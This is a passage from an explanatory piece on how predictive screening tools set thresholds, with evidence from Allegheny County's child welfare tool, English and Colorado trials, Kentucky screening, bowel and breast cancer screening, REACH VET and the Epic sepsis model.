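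The same evaluation includes enough data to estimate the recall of the whole process, with staff and tool together:

| | Before the tool | 2019–20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigated children removed within 180 days | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Other children removed within 180 days | 2.5% | 0.95% |
| Share of all removals that followed a decision to investigate (calculated) | 72% | 88% |

Recall rose by 16 points while the share of children investigated rose by only four. Some of this apparent improvement might not be real, because removal usually follows an investigation. Investigating more high-risk families therefore moves removals from the second row to the first, even if the tool protects no additional children.

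The adjusted rate of removals after an investigation also fell by about a third, from 8.0% to 5.3%. However, removals fell by the same proportion after reports of abuse, which the county always investigates, so the tool was probably not the main cause. The evaluation is also weakened by the gap of more than three years between the two periods, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic during the second, and the county's decision in March 2019 to stop automatically opening a case when an investigation reached its 60th day. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince conclude that the tool and the policies around it brought modest improvements, and that their effects are very hard to separate.

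### Racial disparities

The developers tested the first version with and without race as a variable. Both models caught 49% of Act 33 cases, so the developers left race out. Without it, the share of Black children in the mandatory group was 2.7 times their share in the low-risk group, compared with 3.8 times when the model used race.

The ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that analyses data on rights abuses, later audited the second version. They applied the model's 2021 weights to county records and found that the household rule would put 33% of Black households in the high-risk group, compared with 20% of other households. Scoring whole households instead of individual children generally raised scores for all families.

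Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, the last two of whom helped build the tool, reach a more favourable conclusion. They studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to September 2019 on which staff had discretion, and compared the change in outcomes for reports involving Black children with the change for those involving white children.

Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31%, after the tool's introduction. Among reports with similar scores and circumstances, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and narrowed by 3.1 points. The largest reduction, 6.0 points, was in the highest-risk group. The overall gap grew again in later years, but the reduction in the highest-risk group lasted.

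The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.9 points from 3.7. When Rittenhouse and colleagues used reports that the county must always investigate as a control group, the estimated fall was 1.7 points, with a 95% interval that just includes zero.

The audit and this study can both be right. The audit measures how the tool distributes flags, while Rittenhouse and colleagues measure how staff decisions changed. A default can make staff treat families with the same score more equally, but it also leads to more investigations in whichever group has more high scores. The 2023 evaluation shows both effects:

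| Gap between Black and white children in the share investigated | Before the tool | 2019–20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All children, no adjustment | 6.7 points | 13.5 points |
| After adjusting for risk group, age, earlier reports and other factors | 5.0 points | 3.4 points |

Without adjustment, the gap doubled. Judging by the audit's figures, the high-risk default could explain more than half of the increase. The default raised the investigation rate in that group by about 31 points, and the proportion of Black households in the group was 13 points higher, which adds about four points to the gap (0.31 × 0.13). After adjustment, the overall gap narrowed, though not by a statistically significant amount, and a seven-point gap in the high-risk group disappeared.

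The AFST reduced racial disparities among similar children, but not in the total share investigated in 2019–20, so the heading in the county's 2024 summary, "The AFST is reducing, not increasing, racial disparities," is too simple. The summary also uses an earlier version of the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, in which the estimated reduction in the highest-risk group was 83%, compared with 65% in the 2024 version.

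A study by Cheng and colleagues (2022), which the ACLU cites, found that racial gaps in investigations were smaller under screeners' actual decisions than they would have been if screeners had followed every recommendation. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that nobody intended the tool to work without staff. The finding still matters for a county that wants fewer overrides, since higher compliance could widen the overall gap.

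Rittenhouse and colleagues also counted errors. They define a missed event as a closed report followed by a removal within six months, and a false alarm as an investigation with no removal in that time:

| Per 1,000 reports | Before the tool | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed events, white children | 15.0 | 11.7 |
| Missed events, Black children | 30.2 | 27.0 |
| False alarms, white children | 370 | 356 |
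| False alarms, Black children | 428 | 412 |

They call these false negative and false positive rates, but the figures are shares of all reports, so subtracting the false negative figure from one doesn't give recall. Both kinds of error became less common for white children and for Black children. Missed events fell by about three per 1,000 reports in each group, a drop of 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. In the highest-risk group, missed events fell but false alarms rose, as one would expect when the default is to investigate.

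All these error counts use removal as a proxy for harm, and that proxy may be less accurate for one group than for the other. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince point out that nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in either group, so a narrower gap in investigations could mean fairer treatment or more maltreated children being missed.

The tool has a lower AUC for Black children (0.744 against 0.774, with slightly overlapping 95% intervals), but AUC measures only how well the tool ranks children within each group, not how many it flags.

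## What have tests of other child welfare models found?

Allegheny County's evaluators compared decisions before and after the tool's launch, so they could not fully separate its effects from those of other changes. Researchers elsewhere have run two stricter tests. In England, a research centre set a pass mark before testing its models, and no model reached it. In Colorado, a randomised trial found signs that children had fewer injuries when staff could see a model's scores, even though staff did not investigate more of the children with high scores.

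### The English pass mark

What Works for Children's Social Care, a British research centre, tested machine learning with four English local authorities and published the results in September 2020. *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) explains that the models made predictions at points where a social worker would decide whether to intervene and how much.

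The models predicted eight outcomes, most of them escalations of a case. One was whether, between three months and two years after a referral, a child would have a child protection plan, which authorities draw up for children they consider at risk of significant harm. Another was whether a child would enter care between one and 12 months after an assessment. Like removals in Allegheny County, these outcomes are decisions by the authorities and only a proxy for harm.

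The researchers built four versions of each model to test whether text from social workers' reports improved the predictions, and how well the models did with only historical data, as in real use. A model needed a precision of 65% to count as a success. According to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*, no version of any model achieved this. On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten flags were wrong.

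A model with those average figures has a recall of 20% and a precision of 40%. For every 100 children with the outcome, it flags 50 children, 20 of them correctly, and misses 80. Even a perfect model could not catch more than 50 of the 100 with so few flags. The low recall is therefore partly the result of a high threshold. (This is approximate, because averages from several models do not combine exactly.)

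The researchers set the pass mark in advance, so they could not choose a flattering measure afterwards. But 65% is a demanding standard for screening. Under the threshold rule, flags with a precision of 40% are better than no flags if missing a child is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The second version of Allegheny's model had a precision of 47.6% in its test data, so it would also have failed.

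A given level of precision is also harder to reach for rarer outcomes. Community Care does not report the prevalence of the eight outcomes or the models' AUCs, so it is hard to tell how much better than chance the models were. A precision of 40% would be eight times the prevalence of an outcome that affects 5% of children, but only twice that of one that affects 20%.

The missed children are a more serious problem than the failure to reach 65%. The study warned that the models could discourage social workers from intervening. With a recall of 20%, a model misses four in five of the children who go on to have the outcome, and a social worker who took the absence of a flag as reassurance would be wrong about those children.

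Adding text improved some models and made others worse. Michael Sanders, who led the research centre and co-wrote the study, suggested that the text became less reliable as record systems, working practices and staff changed. He concluded that anyone who says such models work should publish evidence of how well they perform. Jenny Coles, president of the Association of Directors of Children's Services, pointed out that the study had not tried to find out whether machine learning could ever work in this field.

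### The Colorado trial

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado. The county's model predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years of a report. Its developers, who had also worked on Allegheny's tool, trained it on about 500,000 records from across the state. Like Allegheny's tool, it uses LASSO and gives scores from 1 to 20. Its AUC is 0.76, which Grimon and Mills call slightly better than the 0.72 they give for Allegheny's tool, although the second version of that tool also reached 0.76 in its developers' own tests.

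Unlike Allegheny, Larimer set no threshold. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report, and all members had to agree on whether to investigate. They could consult the score but did not have to follow it. Recall and precision therefore have no single value for this tool. By the model's estimates, a child with a score of 20 had a 48% chance of removal, and a child with a score of 15 had a 14% chance. A rule to investigate every child who scored 15 or more would have implied that missing a child who would be removed is about 6 times as bad as investigating one who would not be (0.86 / 0.14).

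The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills randomised households, so a family that was reported again stayed in the same group. Teams saw scores for one group but not for the other. Grimon and Mills then used statewide hospital records to see what happened to the children from 30 days after the report. Using hospital records avoids much of the selective labels problem, as it did in Allegheny's hospital comparison.

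| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 1,000 children without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High priority | 543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance exposure or abuse | 79 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 12 | −16% | 0.59 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. All six measures fell, but none fell significantly at the usual 5% level. For injuries, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 43% to a rise of 2%. In an earlier version of the paper, from January 2025, Grimon and Mills estimated that injuries fell by 29%.

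The strongest overall evidence is that an index giving the six measures equal weight was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the tool (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures before the trial, but not this way of combining them. A simple count of the visits was 13% lower with the tool (p = 0.10). The 11% of children in the tool group whose scores were temporarily unavailable did no better than the control group, which supports the view that the scores caused the improvement.

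The trial is good but not conclusive evidence that the tool helped. The evaluation is part of a research programme led by two of the people behind Allegheny's tool, and the county is wealthier and whiter than most. A trial of a similar tool in another agency found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but it was too small to measure effects on children.

### How the Colorado teams used the scores

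Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. They did not investigate more families overall or become more likely to investigate children with high scores. In both groups, the share of children investigated barely varied with the score.

Grimon and Mills give several reasons. The model uses a family's history but not the new allegation, which may legally require an investigation or rule one out. Many children with high scores already had open cases, and 30% of children with the highest score had been through an investigation in the past year, so another visit might have achieved little.

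With the tool, teams investigated more of the children who came to harm and fewer of those in better health. Their notes suggest that they paid more attention to family structure and recent changes in the family's circumstances. This may be because the score summarised the family's history, which left teams more time to consider the new allegation. The notes fit this explanation but do not prove it.

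The tool may also have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black children. Without it, Black children with below-average risk scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, but with it the rates were about the same. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

Grimon and Mills also estimate what would have happened if the county had required investigations above a certain score. They conclude that staff with the tool probably did better than the score alone would have. They had to estimate this statistically because the law did not allow a trial in which the algorithm made the decisions.

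### Benefits and harms that accuracy measures miss

Recall, precision and AUC compare a model's scores with outcomes. They do not measure what staff would have done without the model, or whether the resulting action helped. The Colorado model's AUC, for example, does not show whether teams used its scores.

Suppose Model B flags 60 of the 100 events, but staff would have investigated 50 of those anyway. The model can then lead them to only 10 more. Model A flags only 30 events, but if staff would have missed 25 of those, it can lead them to 25 more.

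A model can also do harm without any change in its recall. Suppose staff would have investigated 20 of the 40 events that Model B misses, but they close 10 of those reports because the scores are low. The 10 events lost cancel out the 10 gained, so the agency finds no more children than before, even though Model B's recall is still 60%. A randomised trial can detect this because it compares what happens to children with and without the tool.

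Predicting risk also differs from predicting who will benefit. Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Tool* (2019) describes a model that predicted whether a report would lead to a removal if staff investigated it. That is more relevant to the screening decision than a prediction of removal in general. But a child who is very likely to enter care can gain little from another investigation, while one at lower risk might gain a lot. Oregon has since dropped the tool, which Grimon and Mills cite as an example of states holding back from such models because of concerns about bias.

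### When staff ignore middling scores

Any benefit also depends on which scores staff take seriously. They may, for example, act on extreme scores and disregard middling ones.

If staff ignore scores in part of the range, a model's AUC can improve without changing any decision. Model B's third tier contains 30 events and 2,970 non-events, all with the same risk score. Suppose the developer finds a way to rank every event in this tier above every non-event. The tier accounts for 9% of all pairs of an event and a non-event (0.30 × 0.30). Each of those pairs used to count as half and now counts as one, so AUC rises substantially, by 0.045, from 0.827 to 0.872. But if staff ignore scores in that tier, they will investigate the same families as before.

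The Colorado results fit this pattern in part. Teams wrote down middling scores about as often as extreme ones, but the benefits appeared to be greatest for children in the top fifth of risk scores. Teams can write down a score without giving it any weight. In Allegheny County, too, investigation rates changed most in the group with a high-risk default and much less where screeners saw only a number. An agency comparing two models should therefore find out which scores its staff act on and compare how well the models perform on those scores.

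### Predicting severe harm

Some agencies try to predict severe harm instead of removal. New York City has a model for this, and Illinois used a tool called Rapid Safety Feedback before dropping it. According to a course essay published by Harvard, child welfare agencies in at least five states adopted the tool. Its maker, Mindshare Technology, declined to disclose how it worked, even after children it had not marked as high risk died.

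Predicting severe harm avoids the problems of using removal as a proxy, but severe harm is much rarer than removal. Suppose 100 of 100,000 children will suffer severe harm, and a tool has a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%. Its likelihood ratio of 10 would be good for this field. It flags 5,045 children, of whom 50 suffer severe harm, so its precision is about 1%.

Suppose the tool's output gives every flagged child a 90% chance of severe harm. Anyone who believes this will expect about 4,540 of the flagged children to suffer severe harm, when only 50 will. For the 90% figure to be true, the tool would need a likelihood ratio of about 9,000, which means it could raise no more than five false alarms among the 99,900 children who will not suffer severe harm. A more accurate description of the flag would be "a 1 in 100 chance, ten times the average".

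The wording has no effect on AUC, recall or the false positive rate, so a tool can score well on all three and still badly mislead the people who use it. Staff would soon notice that almost none of the "near-certain" cases ended in severe harm, and might start to ignore the flags. The tool would also fail to flag another 50 children who would come to severe harm.

Any tool with a recall below 100% will miss some deaths, so deaths among unflagged children do not by themselves show that a tool is worthless. To judge it, the public would need to know what share of the deaths it missed and what share of children it flagged. An agency can calculate both shares, and check the tool's calibration, without the vendor's formula. Very few cases can disprove a false claim of near-certainty. If none of the first 20 children given a "90% chance" of harm were harmed within the predicted period, the claim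 would almost certainly be wrong.

### Kentucky: missed children without a predictive model

Screening without a predictive model also misses children. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, a memorandum adopted in October 2026, describes how the state decides which reports to investigate. Staff use a Structured Decision Making intake tool, which compares the allegations with set criteria and recommends whether to accept the report. Because the tool is a checklist rather than a predictive model, it has no risk scores and no AUC. The screening process still has a recall, which is the share of reports involving children in danger that it accepts, and this is below 100% because it turns some of those reports away.

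Focal News' *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* (2026) gives the memorandum's figures for 2025:

| What happened to the report | Reports | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigated | 58,778 | 49% |
| Did not meet the criteria | 33,827 | 28% |
| Flagged as needing resources | 27,695 | 23% |

Every year, dozens of Kentucky children die or nearly die after the state has screened out a report about them, according to *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they’re at risk of* (Ladd, 2026). Focal News reports 79 such cases in 2024 and 63 in 2025 among those a state review panel examined. LINK nky reports that the panel reviewed 72 deaths and 176 near-deaths from fiscal year 2024. If the 79 cases are among these 248, about a third of the children had an earlier report that the state screened out, and better screening of those reports could not have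 helped the other two thirds.

The 63 cases in 2025 amount to about one for every 1,000 of the 61,500 reports that the state did not investigate that year. (The comparison is rough because some of the earlier reports date from previous years and some children had several.) The hypothetical tool above, with a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%, would flag about 3,100 of these reports and catch about 32 of the cases. Investigations would rise by only 5%, which would be a strong argument for using such a tool. But its recall would probably be lower in practice, because developers usually train these models on reports that staff chose to investigate.

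An investigation also has to protect the child. In one Kentucky case, the state screened out a report about a household where a five-month-old baby later died while sleeping in a bed with relatives. A caseworker had visited the home a month before the death and judged the sleeping arrangements appropriate.

Screening out reports also protects families from needless investigations, which can be intrusive and traumatic. About 37% of American children experience a child welfare investigation before adulthood. Nationally, people who regularly meet children through their jobs make the most reports. Kentucky requires every adult to report suspected abuse or neglect, as Downs and Barbee (2025) explain in *Understanding Overreporting in Public Schools*. More than a quarter of the reports Kentucky received in 2025 did not meet its criteria.

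According to the memorandum, critics of the process commonly say that the screening criteria are narrower than the law and that staff do not link repeated reports about the same child, both of which could leave children in danger. They also say that screening for neglect fails to distinguish it from poverty, which could lead to needless investigations. A model based on family history, like the one in Colorado, could help link repeated reports, but it could worsen the confusion between neglect and poverty if poor families have longer records.

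Investigating every report would roughly double the number of investigations. Kentucky caseworkers already had an average of 30 cases each in June 2026, above the legal limit of 25, so the extra work could take time away from children already known to be in danger. The state's review panel warned in 2016 that staff might be screening out reports partly to control their workload. If so, the threshold for investigating a report depends partly on staff capacity, although nobody has stated how many missed children would be acceptable to keep workloads down.

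The Legislative Oversight and Investigations Committee (2024) recommended that the state evaluate the accuracy of all its Structured Decision Making tools and review cases where supervisors overrode them. To measure the intake tool's recall, the state would have to find out what happened to the children in the reports it screened out. The review panel's cases provide some of this information, but they include only deaths and near-deaths.

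## How are thresholds set in medical screening?

Medical programmes are often more open about their thresholds than Kentucky's child welfare agency, but they set them in different ways. Surgeons who use the ovarian tumour model ADNEX start from the harm of each kind of mistake. In England's bowel cancer programme and the US programme for veterans at risk of suicide, the choice is limited by how many people staff can follow up. A Swedish trial tested one cut-off for breast screening on about 106,000 women. Epic suggests an alert score to American hospitals that buy its sepsis model.

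### Stated harms: the ADNEX model

ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant before surgery. Malignant tumours call for an advanced operation, while conservative surgery is enough for benign ones. The usual threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unneeded advanced operations for each one that treats a cancer.

Van Calster and colleagues applied this threshold to 894 women:

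| | Cancer | Benign tumour | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of 10% or more: advanced surgery | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Risk below 10%: conservative surgery | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Recall is 95%, precision 72% and accuracy 79%, and the model's AUC is 0.91. Net benefit is

414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.44

This net benefit is about a hundred times Model B's 0.004, mainly because 49% of these women had cancer. Advanced surgery for everyone would have a net benefit of 0.43. Compared with that policy, the model spares 296 women an unneeded advanced operation and misses 20 cancers, or about 15 operations avoided per missed cancer. That is worthwhile if a missed cancer is 9 times as bad as an unneeded operation, but not if it is 16 times as bad, the ratio Wynants and colleagues worked out from rates of death and serious illness. Surgeons who accepted the higher ratio would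 need a lower cut-off. When the cut-off is adjusted to match the ratio, the model has a higher net benefit than either default policy at every threshold from 5% to 40%, the range that clinicians considered reasonable.

ADNEX underestimated risk in these women, so Van Calster and colleagues also tested a recalibrated version. At the same 10% threshold, recall improved, but precision and specificity fell and accuracy fell sharply. A hospital that judged the model by accuracy would have rejected the recalibrated version, even though its risk estimates were closer to patients' actual risks.

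The case shows how to set a threshold from harms, but it doesn't cover rare events. If only 1% of women had cancer, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, precision would be 2.6%. That is below the 10% threshold, so giving no one the advanced operation would be better than following the model at this cut-off.

### Capacity: England's bowel cancer test

England's bowel cancer programme sends people aged 50 to 74 a home kit for the faecal immunochemical test (FIT) every two years. A laboratory measures the blood in a stool sample, and the programme offers anyone above the cut-off further tests, usually a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the large bowel).

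For years, the cut-off for bowel cancer screening in England was 120 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool. In January 2026, NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) announced that it would fall to 80 across the whole country by March 2028. Lincolnshire was in the first wave, in April 2026, according to United Lincolnshire Hospitals' *Changes to bowel cancer screening home-testing to start in April 2026* (2026). During the rollout, a result of 100 leads to a colonoscopy in some parts of England but not in others. The UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) explains that Scotland has always used 80 and Wales has already moved to it.

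NHS England expects the change to find about 600 more cancers a year, an increase of 11%, and 2,000 more people with high-risk polyps, which can turn into cancer. It will require 35% more screening colonoscopies. These estimates match the modelling that the government commissioned from Whyte and Sun (2025), in *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test (FIT)*, which gives these annual figures for England:

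| Cut-off | People examined | Cancers found | High-risk polyps found | Bleeds | Perforated bowels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 78,522 | 6,292 | 7,499 | 47 | 86 |
| 100 | 90,422 | 6,624 | 8,011 | 55 | 99 |
| 80 | 106,863 | 6,955 | 9,516 | 65 | 117 |
| 60 | 131,888 | 7,286 | 11,022 | 80 | 144 |
| 40 | 178,138 | 10,763 | 21,141 | 108 | 195 |
| 20 | 301,425 | 12,088 | 28,369 | 182 | 329 |

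Moving from 120 to 80 means about 28,000 more people examined and, because some need more than one test, about 43,000 more colonoscopies. It finds 663 more cancers. (Adding up the report's figures for separate age groups gives 619.)

If only the harm to patients mattered, the cut-off would be much lower. The National Screening Committee's preferred value is 20. Whyte and Sun estimate that, in the long run, lowering the cut-off from 120 to 80 would prevent 867 bowel cancer deaths a year, and lowering it to 20 would prevent 3,706. A cut-off of 20 would also cause about 240 more perforations and 135 more bleeds a year than 120, but these harms are small compared with the number of deaths prevented.

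Staffing is the obstacle to a cut-off of 20, which would mean examining almost four times as many people as a cut-off of 120. Cancer Research UK says the committee plans to work towards 20 as capacity for colonoscopy and pathology allows. Even the rollout of 80 is phased so that screening centres can recruit. According to Bowel Cancer UK, an earlier Sheffield report found that England had enough colonoscopies only for a cut-off of 161, and only for people aged 51 to 65.

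### What the new cut-off implies

The modelling also shows roughly how many false alarms come with each extra case found at the new cut-off. At a cut-off of 120, about 8% of the people examined have cancer. Among the extra 28,000 people examined at 80, only 2.3% do, or one for every 42 without it. But doctors can remove a high-risk polyp before it becomes a cancer, so it makes sense to count high-risk polyps as events too, which gives fewer than 10 people without an event for each person with one. As with removals and deaths in Allegheny County, whether the cut-off looks cautious or generous depends on which event is counted.

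The 11% increase in cancers found is much less certain than the table suggests. England's programme examines only people above its cut-off, so its records can't show how many cancers lie below it, which is the verification problem again. Whyte and Sun therefore relied on a pilot from 2014 that also followed up people with lower results. It found 73 cancers:

| Cut-off | Cancers in the pilot |
| --- | --- |
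| 150 | 36 |
| 120 | 38 (interpolated) |
| 100 | 40 |
| 80 | 42 (interpolated) |
| 60 | 44 |
| 40 | 65 |
| 20 | 73 |

The estimate of 663 extra cancers a year comes from the ratio of two interpolated numbers, 42 and 38, which differ by four cancers. The jump in the national table between 60 and 40 has the same source and could be partly chance. Whyte and Sun call the pilot small and recommend a study that follows up people with lower results. The eight services that switched first have already found more than 60 additional cancers and nearly 500 high-risk polyps, which supports the direction of the estimate.

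NHS England also expects to save £32 million a year. In the model, this figure is the reduction in cancer treatment costs, before subtracting the cost of the extra colonoscopies.

The programme could also find more cancers by getting more people with a positive result to attend a follow-up examination. In 2023, 76% of them did. Raising attendance to about 85% at the old cut-off would find roughly as many extra cancers as lowering the cut-off to 80, with about 8,000 more examinations instead of 28,000. This assumes that the people who now stay away have cancer as often as those who attend. Some who stay away may be too ill for a colonoscopy, so the programme could not examine all of them.

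Family doctors use the same test for patients with symptoms, with a cut-off of 10. A given result means a higher risk in someone who has symptoms, so a lower cut-off is reasonable. But both groups need the same colonoscopy staff. Whyte and Sun recommend comparing precision for cancer in patients with symptoms, people screened, and people under surveillance before deciding where to add capacity. If an extra colonoscopy would find far more disease in one group than in another, moving capacity to that group would help even without hiring anyone.

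### A fixed share: REACH VET

REACH VET, the veterans' suicide prevention programme, has an explicit capacity limit. Every month, it selects the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk at each medical facility (McCarthy, *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*). A coordinator then alerts each patient's clinicians, who review the patient's care and contact the patient.

The 0.1% did not come from a cost ratio. In the original research, patients in that group died by suicide at 30 times the average rate, according to *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, and the programme made them its focus. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, tested the original model on about 6.3 million patients in five separate months of 2018. These are the monthly averages:

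| Event within 30 days | All patients | Flagged patients (about 6,280) | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide | 179 | 3.4 | 1.9% | 0.05% |
| Suicide or attempt | 2,236 | 325 | 14.5% | 5.2% |

(They ranked patients nationally instead of by facility, so the programme's real figures may differ slightly.)

The model's recall of 1.9% is 19 times what random flagging would achieve at the same flag rate, so it does find people at unusually high risk. But a programme that reaches only one patient in a thousand can't prevent most suicides, even if every contact works.

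The precision of 5.2% for attempts and deaths is well above the 0.8% at which Ross and colleagues found that follow-up calls would be cost-effective in primary care. The department could therefore probably justify flagging many more patients, if its outreach worked as well as those calls and cost no more. It would need more coordinators to do so. Some coordinators have already said that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to reach veterans who did not respond (Government Executive, *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, 2025).

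Flagging a small fixed share of patients lets staff act on nearly every flag. By September 2021, clinicians had reviewed the care of 99% of flagged patients and tried to contact 99%, and 89% of those attempts succeeded. In Allegheny County, by comparison, staff investigated only 61% of reports with the first version's "mandatory" flag.

Flagging the same share of patients at each facility spreads the work in proportion to the number of patients, but a facility with many high-risk patients leaves some of them unflagged while another flags people at lower risk. If the scores are comparable across facilities, a single national threshold would find more events for the same number of flags, but it would send more work to some facilities than to others.

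Version 2.0 of the model has been in use since June 2025. It adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as risk factors and drops race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Critics had objected that the old model treated being a white man as a stronger sign of risk than factors that mainly affect women. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* says the new version uses data from more than 7 million veterans and 650 predictors, and is better at identifying cases.

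With the flag rate fixed at 0.1%, even a model that flagged twice as many of the patients who die by suicide would raise recall only from 1.9% to 3.8%. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who refined the original model, suggests applying a different model only to recently hospitalised veterans. He told Government Executive that this would reach three times as many people who go on to die by suicide, for the same money and effort.

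### A trial: AI in Swedish breast screening

In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

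Unlike the others, this cut-off decides only how many radiologists read a woman's mammogram, not whether she is cleared or called back. If a woman with cancer scores 9, one radiologist still reads her mammogram and could find the cancer, so a mistake at this cut-off does less harm than a mistake at a cut-off of 120 in bowel screening.

The reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If the control group had two readings per woman, the AI group had about 1.12, so roughly one mammogram in eight had a second reader.

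The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next round. Gommers and colleagues reported the final results in January 2026:

| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4% to 84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women (calculated) | 6.4 | 5.0 |

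Interval cancers were 12% less frequent with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial therefore does not show that AI reduced them, contrary to AusDoc's headline. It was designed to show that AI was not much worse, with a margin set in advance at 20% more interval cancers. The upper limit of 18% is just inside that margin.

The trial's 20% margin contains an implicit judgement about harms. The researchers would have called the new method acceptable even with about 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women, in exchange for less reading.

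The improvement in recall also needs careful interpretation. Recall here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that were found at screening. The last row of the table follows from the two rates above it, and its 29% increase matches the increase in detection that The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared before the next screening round, but recall counts them all as successes. Some would have been found at that round, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm.

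The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds, such as invasive cancers (75 against 89) and larger tumours (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present these results as descriptive only.

The trial tested one cut-off as part of a package. It provides good evidence that reading mammograms this way is safe, but it can't show whether a second reading of mammograms that scored 9 would also have found more cancers, or whether the gain came from the cut-off or from the marks on the images. A trial of several cut-offs would need far more women because interval cancers are rare. A cheaper method is to model the alternatives, as England did for bowel screening, and then test the chosen one.

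### A vendor's default: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a medical records software company, sells a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold, staff get an alert.

The first version of the Epic sepsis model came out in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it widely. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan found that its AUC there was 0.63 and that it raised alerts for 18% of hospital patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* gives a recall of 33% and a precision of 12% at the standard alerting threshold. Random alerts for 18% of patients would have had a recall of 18%. Later tests had similar results on average. TechTarget reports a review of studies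 published up to August 2025 in which the model had a mean AUC of 0.65.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it. They compared the systems at the score that gave a recall of 60% in each:

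| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version performed better than the first at all four sites. But the score needed for the same recall ranged from 14 to 37, so no single default threshold could suit every site. An alert threshold of 25, for example, would have caught fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan and more than 60% at the other three sites.

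MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its precision was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common there.

Even the 60% recall is too high if the earliest cases are counted. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before they had a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable that early. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower recall to 42% in Michigan, 48% at MetroHealth, 51% in Oregon and 54% at Emory. Doctors may recognise many of these patients without help, but a hospital should know that the model can't flag them.

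Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the unadjusted second version in three hospitals near Boston, at the score of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Over 31,951 hospital stays, recall was 62%, precision 14.5% and AUC 0.86. The same score had very different effects by age:

| Age | Prevalence of sepsis | Recall | False positive rate |
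| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 0.8% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 9% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 32% |

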